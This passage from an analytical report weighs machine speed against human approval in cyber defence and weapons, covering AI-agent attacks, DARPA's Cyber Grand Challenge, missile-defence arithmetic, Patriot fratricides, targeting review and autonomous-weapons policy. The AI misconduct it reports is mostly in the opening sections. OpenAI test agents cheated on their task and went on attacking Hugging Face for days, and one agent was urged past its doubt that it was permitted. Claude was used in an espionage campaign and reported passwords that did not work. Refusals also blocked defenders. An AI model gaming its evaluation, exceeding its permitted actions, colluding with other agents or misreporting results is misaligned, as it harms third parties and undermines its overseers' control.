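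In this case a safety constraint did hinder a defender, and the defender's complaint was fair. Hugging Face wrote in its announcement that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while Hugging Face's own work was blocked. Fortune (2026) reported that this part of the announcement attracted even more attention than the attack. But Hugging Face gave no figure for the time it lost, and it needed the models for analysis after the attack had come to light, so the refusals don't explain why the agents had 58 hours. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

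It later emerged that the attacking models lacked restrictions because OpenAI had removed them for the test. OpenAI then ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. In a separate experiment, the instructions and software that surround the commercial product reduced the models' tendency to break into other systems by more than 99%. Both results are preliminary and come from the company responsible. If they hold up, constraints similar to those that delayed the defenders' analysis would have prevented most of the attack activity.

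*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) treats the companies' reports as preliminary evidence until somebody else confirms them. It also identifies the difficulty with the filters, which is that an investigator and an attacker may submit identical code. A filter that receives only the code can't tell them apart, however capable it is. Information about who is asking might solve this, but more reasoning time would not.

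### The decisions attackers keep

People gave the OpenAI agents a task but made none of the decisions during the attack. Attackers who want something specific have so far kept more control. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic believed the group was working for the Chinese state.

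Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People still made four to six critical decisions in each operation, such as whether to go from studying a target to attacking it and which data to take. They also had reason to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for them to verify its account.

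If an attacker paused for six human decisions of an hour each, the pauses would take up less than 2 per cent of Mandiant's median dwell time. The same oversight would harm a defender much more after an alarm, because he can't choose when to pause.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives a reason to expect some of these decisions to remain. Lohn separates single actions from the operations they belong to. Many single actions are already so fast that AI cannot improve them much, but AI can speed up slow technical work such as finding flaws and writing patches.

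Cyber operations take longer than the individual actions in them because people and organisations have to decide what they want. A spy agency, for example, has to choose between using its access now, which would reveal it, and continuing to listen. A company has to decide which services its security team may shut down and who will answer to the customers. Faster computers don't resolve these questions. Lohn expects the delay to last as long as people try to keep control over the humans or machines that act for them.

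Handing the decisions to an AI would save some of that time. Lohn doubts that even a superhuman AI would save all of it, because the people it works for may disagree or may not have said what they want, and the AI would have to ask them. This is a problem for a system that predicts its overseers' approval, since they may have no settled opinion to predict. An AI could instead guess and go ahead, so Lohn thinks the pace of operations depends mostly on brazenness and on how willing people are to delegate. For the same reason, fear that a rival has delegated may speed up operations more than any advance in the technology.

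Lohn calls these judgements preliminary, and they rest more on argument than on data. The Hugging Face attack provides a partial test, because the agents weren't slowed down by what anyone wanted. Most had already got the correct answer to their test problem by cheating, but they believed that the scoring system would also check how they had got it. Some kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't contain. A person who knew what the test was for could have told them to stop within a minute. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the agents' extra work did not raise their scores.

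The agents also delayed each other. One asked the others to hold off while it prepared to copy a dataset, and they waited for its permission. Early on 13 July the agents had an attack on OpenAI's package service ready, but they waited for a signal and carried it out five hours and 40 minutes later. Another agent paused because it doubted that it was allowed to attack Hugging Face, until a second agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Removing people from an operation therefore removes anyone who might have refused to go ahead, but it doesn't eliminate waiting, at least when many agents have to avoid interfering with each other.

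### What software may do without asking

Companies usually let software take some defensive actions immediately and require human approval for others. Software typically can disconnect one employee's laptop without approval, because this affects one person and somebody can reverse it in minutes. Shutting down the system that takes customers' payments normally needs approval.

False alarms largely determine which actions software should take without waiting for a person. Suppose a detector raises 50 false alarms for every real intrusion, and acting at once cuts the chance of a $1 million loss by ten percentage points. Acting at once then saves an average of $100,000 per intrusion. If wrongly disconnecting a laptop costs $100, the 50 mistakes cost $5,000, and the software should act alone. If wrongly shutting down the payment system costs $50,000, the 50 mistakes cost $2.5 million, and the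 software should wait for a person's approval.

With these invented figures, the software should act by itself whenever a mistake costs less than $2,000 ($100,000 ÷ 50). Faster attacks raise that limit because they make waiting more dangerous. A more accurate detector also raises it. With five false alarms per intrusion instead of 50, the limit would be $20,000. A company worried about slow approval may therefore gain more by improving its detector than by loosening its approval rule.

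The calculation treats the 50 mistakes as separate events, but copies of the same software can all make the same mistake at once. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus program identified an essential part of Windows XP as a virus and removed it. Computers in companies, hospitals and police departments restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update was available for 78 minutes and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This was a programming error, not a false alarm, but both updates spread because security software updates itself quickly to keep up with attackers.

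Limiting how many laptops the software can disconnect guards against a faulty detector better than requiring a manager to approve each disconnection. A company might let its software disconnect up to 20 laptops an hour and require a person's consent for any more. The software could then respond immediately to an intruder on one machine, while a faulty detector could disconnect only 20 laptops an hour without consent. The weakness is that an intruder could use up the limit by setting off 20 false alarms before attacking.

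### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the best-known contest between fully automatic defences in Las Vegas in August 2016. For 96 rounds, seven machines had to find flaws in programs they had never seen, write repairs, and attack their rivals' copies, while the people who had built them could only watch.

DARPA's scoring rules penalised hasty defence. In each round, a machine's score for a program was the product of three numbers, for availability, security and successful attacks on others. The security number was 2 if no rival broke into the program and 1 if one did. Installing a repair took the program offline for a round, which reduced that round's score to zero. A repair that slowed the program or stopped it working properly also lowered the availability number for as long as it stayed in place.

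Leaving out the points for attacks, a machine that installed a perfect repair therefore lost 2 points, as many as it would lose if rivals broke in for two rounds. If the repair also cut availability by 10 per cent for the following 50 rounds, the machine would lose another 10 points. The repair would then be worth installing only if rivals would otherwise have broken into the program in more than 12 of the 51 rounds. A machine that repaired every flaw as soon as it found one could lose to a machine that left some flaws unrepaired.

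The winner, Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, malfunctioned partway through the contest and did little for much of the rest of it. Its programs kept running and earning points, and it still came first, so even in a contest run at machine speed, a system could be inactive for hours and not lose.

DARPA chose these rules, and a different formula would have rewarded different behaviour. A break-in during the contest halved the points for one program in one round, while a company that suffers a real one might lose its customers. The programs were also small and ran on a simplified operating system made for the event. On real networks, an automatic defence still needs some estimate of the disruption its own actions cause, because otherwise it will ignore that disruption when deciding whether to make a repair.

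### Restricted access to capable models

Developers can keep dangerous abilities from attackers through refusals like those Hugging Face met, or by withholding the whole model from most customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, its most capable model for finding software flaws at the time, only to a limited group of companies and organisations that maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a model as good.

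Restricting a model to selected defenders leaves other defenders with weaker tools, and attackers too, unless the attackers steal access or obtain a similar model elsewhere. Whether this delay helps on balance depends on what the selected defenders do with it. Suppose that a model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software and that the maintainers can repair ten a day, so repairing them all takes 100 days. If attackers get an equivalent model after 120 days, they can't exploit any of those flaws, provided that users have installed the repairs. If they get it after 30 days, 700 of the flaws are still unrepaired.

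The lead may be short, because OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including ones that anyone can download, to soon match the abilities of its agents that attacked Hugging Face. Limits on customers also don't apply to what a developer runs in its own laboratory. Those agents were mostly copies of a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no rule about who could buy access would have stopped them.

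A restriction on an AI model is worst for defenders when they discover it during an attack. They have to work out why the model refuses, find another, install it and learn whether it is good enough. Hugging Face recommends that companies choose and test in advance a model that runs on their own machines, and noze suggests writing the choice into the incident response plan. Hugging Face had the hardware and specialists to set up a model in a hurry, which many companies would not.

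Developers could also verify users in advance. Months before an attack, a company's security team could prove its identity and receive permission to submit attack code for analysis. The model would then not have to infer the team's purpose during the attack, and an extra week spent on the identity check would not delay the response. As with other forms of pre-authorisation, an intruder who took over the team's account would also gain its permission, so the developer would still need to monitor how the account is used.

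## Missile defence and weapons: how long approval takes and what it costs

A warship's crew can calculate when a missile will arrive by dividing its distance by its speed, whereas a network defender rarely knows how long an intruder needs. The crew can also work out how many shots they would lose while waiting for permission to fire.

### Shots lost to approval

Suppose, using invented figures, that a ship's radar detects a missile 30 km away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres a second. The engagement window is at most 100 seconds. The ship fires an interceptor, watches whether it hits, and fires again if it misses. Each shot takes 20 seconds and has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, so the missile survives *n* shots with probability 0.3ⁿ. An officer takes 20 seconds to approve a shot.

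| | Missile at 300 m/s (100 seconds) | Missile at 1,000 m/s (30 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 5 shots, 0.24% get through | 1 shot, 30% get through |
| One approval, before the first shot | 4 shots, 0.81% | No shots, 100% |
| Approval before every shot | 2 shots, 9% | No shots, 100% |

Requiring a single approval more than triples the risk that the slower missile gets through, but it still gets through less than once in 100 attacks. Many captains would accept that risk for a chance to notice that the supposed missile was an airliner. Requiring approval for every shot is much worse, and mostly makes the officer answer the same question again. A ship that needs approval never fires at the faster missile.

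In 20 seconds the slower missile covers 6 km and the faster one 20 km, so the ship could make up for the delay by detecting the missile that much farther away. Its own radar may not be able to do this, because the earth curves. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from only about 28 km away. An aircraft overhead can detect it from much farther away, and its warning would give the officer time to think without losing a chance to fire.

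A ship can also make up for a lack of time by firing more interceptors. If it has time for only one attempt, it can fire two at once, which cuts the fast missile's chance of getting through from 30 per cent to 9 per cent. An officer who has to approve every attempt against the slow missile could also approve two interceptors each time. That brings the risk back down to 0.81 per cent, but the ship then uses an average of 2.2 interceptors per missile instead of 1.4, and it can't easily reload at sea.

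The smallest percentages in the table are unrealistically low, because shots can all miss for the same reason. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the missile's jamming defeats every interceptor, the risk is 5.2 per cent without approval and 5.8 per cent with one approval, so the delay adds much less to the risk than the jamming does.

### When missiles arrive together

An attacker who knows that a ship can fire five times will send more than one missile. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, published a model of such attacks in 1995. It treats a sea battle as an exchange of salvos, batches of missiles that arrive at about the same time. If *A* attacking ships each fire α accurate missiles, *B* defending ships can each stop *y* of them, and *w* hits put a ship out of action, the defender loses

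(α*A* − *yB*) / *w*

ships, but never fewer than none or more than all of them.

Lost shots enter the model through *y*. Five shots with a 70 per cent chance of hitting stop 3.5 missiles on average, four shots stop 2.8, and two stop 1.4. For a fleet of three ships that can each take two hits, the losses are:

| Missiles in the salvo | Ships lost, no approval | One approval per ship | Approval for every shot |
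|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 15 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |

A single approval does not let any more missiles through when six are fired, because the fleet has shots to spare. When the salvo is larger than the fleet can stop, each lost shot lets through another 0.7 missiles on average. This effect is far larger than it was against a single missile.

The losses also build up over successive exchanges. Suppose fleets A and B each have three ships, and every ship fires four missiles at the same moment. The fleets are identical except that B needs one approval per ship. In the first exchange, A loses 0.75 ships and B loses 1.8. B's remaining 1.2 ships can stop only about three of the next nine missiles, so the second exchange destroys them, while A stops everything B fires. A difference of one shot in five therefore decides the battle. This is stronger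 support for the claim that the slower side loses than most of the arguments its supporters offer.

But the result depends on both fleets firing at the same moment. If B finds A first and fires a salvo before A can reply, A starts its first attack with 2.25 ships and sinks only 0.3 of B's. B then wins by its third salvo, even though it still waits for approval in defence. Hughes stressed finding the enemy and attacking effectively first, which depends far more on scouting than on the last 20 seconds.

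The model also works with averages, so it predicts no losses when ships fire 15 shots at nine missiles. In practice, at least one missile would get through about 13 per cent of the time, even if no two ships wasted shots on the same missile.

### Aegis and Patriot

Navies and armies solved the timing problem decades ago by having people give approval earlier. Aegis crews give most of their approval before a deployment. The system then gets from detection to firing in seconds, according to ARI, while supervisors can override its choice of which weapon to use against which target. Patriot, the US Army's missile system for use against aircraft and ballistic missiles, works similarly. In semi-automatic mode an operator must order each launch, while in automatic mode the system launches unless the operator stops it.

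In automatic mode the defender loses no shots waiting for a human decision, which corresponds to the top row of the first table. But the operator has only seconds to notice a mistake, and in 2003 Patriot crews in Iraq and Kuwait twice failed to do so.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own, and the battery's crew believed they were defending themselves. ARI says that the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact and was in effect only a witness, but the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry put the time the crew had to decide at about a minute.

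The board found several causes. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The battery had no working link to the wider air-defence network, so nobody could tell the crew what the track was. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The board also blamed training that taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

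A short delay would probably have saved two lives, even if nobody had used the time to judge wisely. The crew could not know that, and if the track had been a real missile, waiting might have killed them.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after its computer misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, which should have prevented a hasty launch. According to *Army of None* (2018), a book by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, the crew switched the launchers to ready in case they needed to fire. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired at once. The standby order failed as a safeguard because the crew had lost track of what the system would do next.

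The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which the war in Iraq did not involve. Iraq made nine ballistic-missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four friendly aircraft along with the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its targets would be friendly. A setting that suits a saturation attack can therefore be unsuitable when missiles are few and friendly aircraft are many, even with the same machine and crew.

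Some defences act too fast for a person to approve each interception. ARI gives the examples of Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds. A vehicle's commander can decide only whether to switch the system on, and ideally considers the infantry walking alongside when doing so.

### Experiments with people in the way

The experiment people cite most often on the drawbacks of human review is a US Army simulation called SESU. DARPA's *SESU* describes a unit of 200 to 300 soldiers that has to hold off a much larger enemy. In the simulation, soldiers commanded swarms of drones and ground robots that could find and attack targets by themselves. One of the experts involved described the results at an Army conference in October 2020, which journalists could attend if they named no participants.

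According to the original report in Breaking Defense, he said the humans "constantly want to interrupt" the robots. Sending a picture of the target, letting someone look at it, and waiting for them to press the button took "an eternity at machine speed", he said, and "if we slow the AI to human speed…we're going to lose."

That last remark was a warning about future wars. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* says that the interruptions slowed units enough to make them lose to others with less human involvement. The original report does not support that claim, because it contains no response times, no win rates and no comparison between units with more and less supervision. Later readers could easily mistake the claim for a measured result.

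SESU's simulation also favoured the robots. Breaking Defense pointed out that AI could not yet run such swarms in the real world, but could in a radically simplified simulation. A simulation without confusing objects or civilians who look like soldiers removes most of the mistakes reviewers are meant to catch, but keeps the full delay of review. It therefore can't show whether review is worth the delay, though it is a good way to study how robots might fight.

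The same article says human approval also depends on a link to the operator, which the enemy may jam and which must be strong enough to carry a clear picture or video of the target. Ukraine partly solved this problem when it attacked Russian airfields with drones in June 2025. Operators chose the groups of targets in advance, according to Just Security, and the drones could finish the attack if they lost the signal.

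The other problem was that people who direct an AI closely limit it to tactics they could have thought of themselves. Researchers at the conference said that AI had discovered effective tricks nobody expected, but most of its strange ideas don't work, and it finds the good ones by playing thousands or millions of games. That is an argument for letting it experiment in simulation, where officers can study a new tactic before anyone uses it in a war.

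An earlier Army wargame, reported by Breaking Defense (2019), suggests otherwise. A platoon reinforced with robots sent its drones ahead and found the enemy, but it couldn't attack until its ground vehicles caught up, and the enemy used the time to prepare. The platoon won anyway, and over repeated runs its players added more control measures and "more of … a human in the loop". By the second or third run with the advanced equipment, they could coordinate the drones with the ground robots. The drones had been waiting for the ground vehicles, so human control that kept them together did little harm and may have helped. This exercise was also small, and the improvement could have come from the players learning as they went.

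The US Air Force's DASH experiments measured how long it takes to come up with options, the step before approval. A general told a conference that in a 2025 run, software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people needed about 16 minutes to produce three. He said that not all of the software's ideas were workable. The Air Force says that in a later run, 97 per cent of the best software's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the options people produced in about 19 minutes.

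The U.S. Army similarly claims that COA-GPT, an experimental planning program, could cut planning time from days or hours to seconds (*Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*). Both services are describing their own projects.

These results weaken the case for removing people from the decision. Based on the 2025 figures, if an officer takes two minutes to choose, software would cut the whole process from 18 minutes to just over two, with the officer still deciding. An opponent who also removed the officer would save only those two minutes, which matters when a missile is on its way but hardly matters when deciding where to send a battalion. The danger is that two minutes is too short to compare ten plans properly, and the officer simply picks the first one listed.

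### Choosing whom to attack

The time a force has to approve a defence against a missile depends on how soon the missile will arrive. For its own attacks, the time depends on how long each target stays in place. A bridge does not move, but a mobile missile launcher may leave at any moment. If a launcher stays put for an hour on average, it has a 15 per cent chance of getting away during a ten-minute review and about a half per cent chance during a 20-second review. Whether the longer review is worth the added risk depends on what the launcher could do next and who else might be near it.

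Most AI-assisted targeting, like a strike on a bridge, leaves more time for approval than intercepting a missile in flight. In April 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military's Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. This investigation is the source of press reports that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each name. The officers also said that a sample check had found the system wrong about one time in ten.

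The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Such a rule doesn't show how long analysts spent on each target. The 20-second figure comes from the recollections of a few officers, and practice may have varied between units and over time.

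If the officers' figures are right, checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Checking each for ten minutes would take about 6,200 hours, or 39 days' work for 20 people. If one name in ten was wrong and the longer check caught half of those, removing each wrong name would take a little over three hours of extra work.

That is a shortage of staff, which an army can address by training more reviewers or working through the list more slowly. Extra officers would not help a ship with 30 seconds left. Speed still has some value, since a suspect may leave a building or join an attack while his name is in the queue. But the list was compiled over weeks or longer, so few of the names could have needed an answer within a minute.

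The 2026 war with Iran raised the same question about American targeting. ARI writes that Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software, and helped generate targets. Senators wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties. According to NDTV, the Pentagon has announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

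The Pentagon says that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It did not say how long commanders spend on each decision, so it is unclear whether they had time to disagree with the software. No one outside the investigation knows whether AI or a hurried check had any part in the strike on the school. But schools and naval bases can't move, so spending an extra hour comparing the target with recent pictures would probably have disadvantaged the attackers very little.

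### Judgement before the shot

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that checking each shot is the least reliable way to prevent mistakes. For example, if soldiers see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat, they can miss a real attacker or kill an innocent driver, and anything that reduces one risk increases the other. Santoro thinks commanders should set the balance between these risks in advance instead of leaving it to a tired soldier with seconds to decide. During operations, he thinks people should watch for signs that the system as a whole is going wrong.

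Critics argue that battles differ too much for a model to have learned what to do in each one. Santoro replies that a situation too new for the model would probably defeat a hurried operator as well. That is persuasive if both have the same information and must decide immediately. But the decision about the van can wait unless it is driving at someone. A drone can follow it for ten minutes, and if it stops outside a school and children climb out, the decision no longer requires a careful balancing of risks. Software could also wait and watch if its designers gave it that option and a reason to use it.

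Feldman, Dant and Dreany develop the idea of watching the whole system in *War Elephants* (2024). Ancient armies could not direct every step an elephant took in battle, so they relied on handlers who knew the animal and could tell when it was about to panic. The paper proposes "AI Operators" who would look for patterns in how autonomous weapons behave and withdraw those that start to go wrong. In one of its examples, the defenders of Megara in 266 BC covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them at the besiegers' elephants, which had not been trained for this and fled.

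This kind of supervision adds no delay to a single shot, but a supervisor may need to see several mistakes before detecting a pattern. At Megara the handlers presumably saw the panic as soon as it began and could do little about it. The Patriot crews' first visible mistake killed an aircrew. Commanders reacted, but the second aircraft was lost ten days later. Watching for patterns works much better for a swarm that attacks many cheap targets than for a battery that may fire one fatal shot in a month.

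Approval given in advance can also go out of date. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the commander's approval covers searching for each tank, or who would be responsible if the drones hit something else. Pre-authorisation saves the time needed to ask for approval, but someone still has to decide how long that approval remains valid.

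### US rules on time-critical defence

The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gives no number of seconds, so it affects speed mostly through its exemptions. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before forces use it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists defences exempt from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that protect bases against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" and weapons that protect vehicles, ships or aircraft with people on board.

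The exemption covers only weapons aimed at equipment. The Department of Defense's earlier version of the directive, issued in 2012, stated this limit more directly, allowing supervised weapons to select their own targets in local defence "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". For more than a decade, then, US policy has allowed machines to select targets when there is too little time for human approval, provided a person can stop them, but has not extended this exemption to human targets.

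The 2023 version slightly widens the exemption to include weapons that defend drones and robotic vehicles, again only if they target equipment. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. A robot has no crew to save, so the reason for acting within seconds is weaker than it is on a ship. Robots can also go where no soldier would, so their weapons may be used in "self-defence" in the middle of enemy territory.

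In June 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order to speed up the use of AI in national security. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether he met the deadline. The order also makes commanders and agency heads answerable for lawful use of AI at every level, so an officer who lets a machine decide is still responsible for what it does.

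### The UN talks

No treaty sets a minimum time for a person to approve an attack, and one is unlikely before 2028. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (December 2025), an expert group's working draft of possible rules, would forbid states to make or buy autonomous weapons that they cannot use in line with the laws of war. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's chair asked delegates whether people could exercise this control indirectly in some situations, for instance before the system selected its target.

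If a human can decide in advance, Aegis can comply without slowing down, and so could a swarm sent out with a list of permitted targets. Some governments want that reading. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey then said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Governments therefore agreed on the wording but still disagree about when a human has to decide.

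The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Its members agreed to spend up to two years working out an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, and the experts will recommend whether it should be binding. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. The month before the conference, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

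The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed to start negotiating rules on AI weapons at once. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, which both want more freedom to develop these weapons, for blocking stronger language. A country that accepted slower responses under such a treaty would want its rivals to do the same, but those rivals can refuse because the talks require consensus.

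The Red Cross was disappointed by the result. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its ban would not cover a predictable system that shoots down missiles. This is close to the Pentagon's own exemption, and governments might agree more easily on what a machine may target than on how long a person must think.

### The dispute with Anthropic

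Response time also came up in the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, which became public in February 2026. The company was willing to supply the military but wanted to keep its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei justified the weapons limit by saying that current models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use, a general aim set out in its January memorandum on AI.

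Response time became part of the dispute when Michael asked Amodei about incoming missiles. A defence official told *The Washington Post* that Amodei had answered, in effect, that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work something out. Anthropic called that account false and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

If the official was right, the call could have used up the 90 seconds that Michael allowed for a hypersonic missile. But Anthropic said the permission was already in place, in which case approval would have taken no time.

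The government opposed suppliers' limits in general. It labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court. Trump's June 2026 order then directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit what the government may do with their products. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says many people regard this rule as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

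Missile defence was an odd test for a limit on Claude. Aegis and Patriot were firing automatically, using purpose-built software, long before language models existed. Claude reportedly helped generate targets in the war with Iran, work where a commander usually has minutes or hours to check the result. The military would lose the most time to Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons if it wanted Claude to choose and attack those targets without waiting for the commander.
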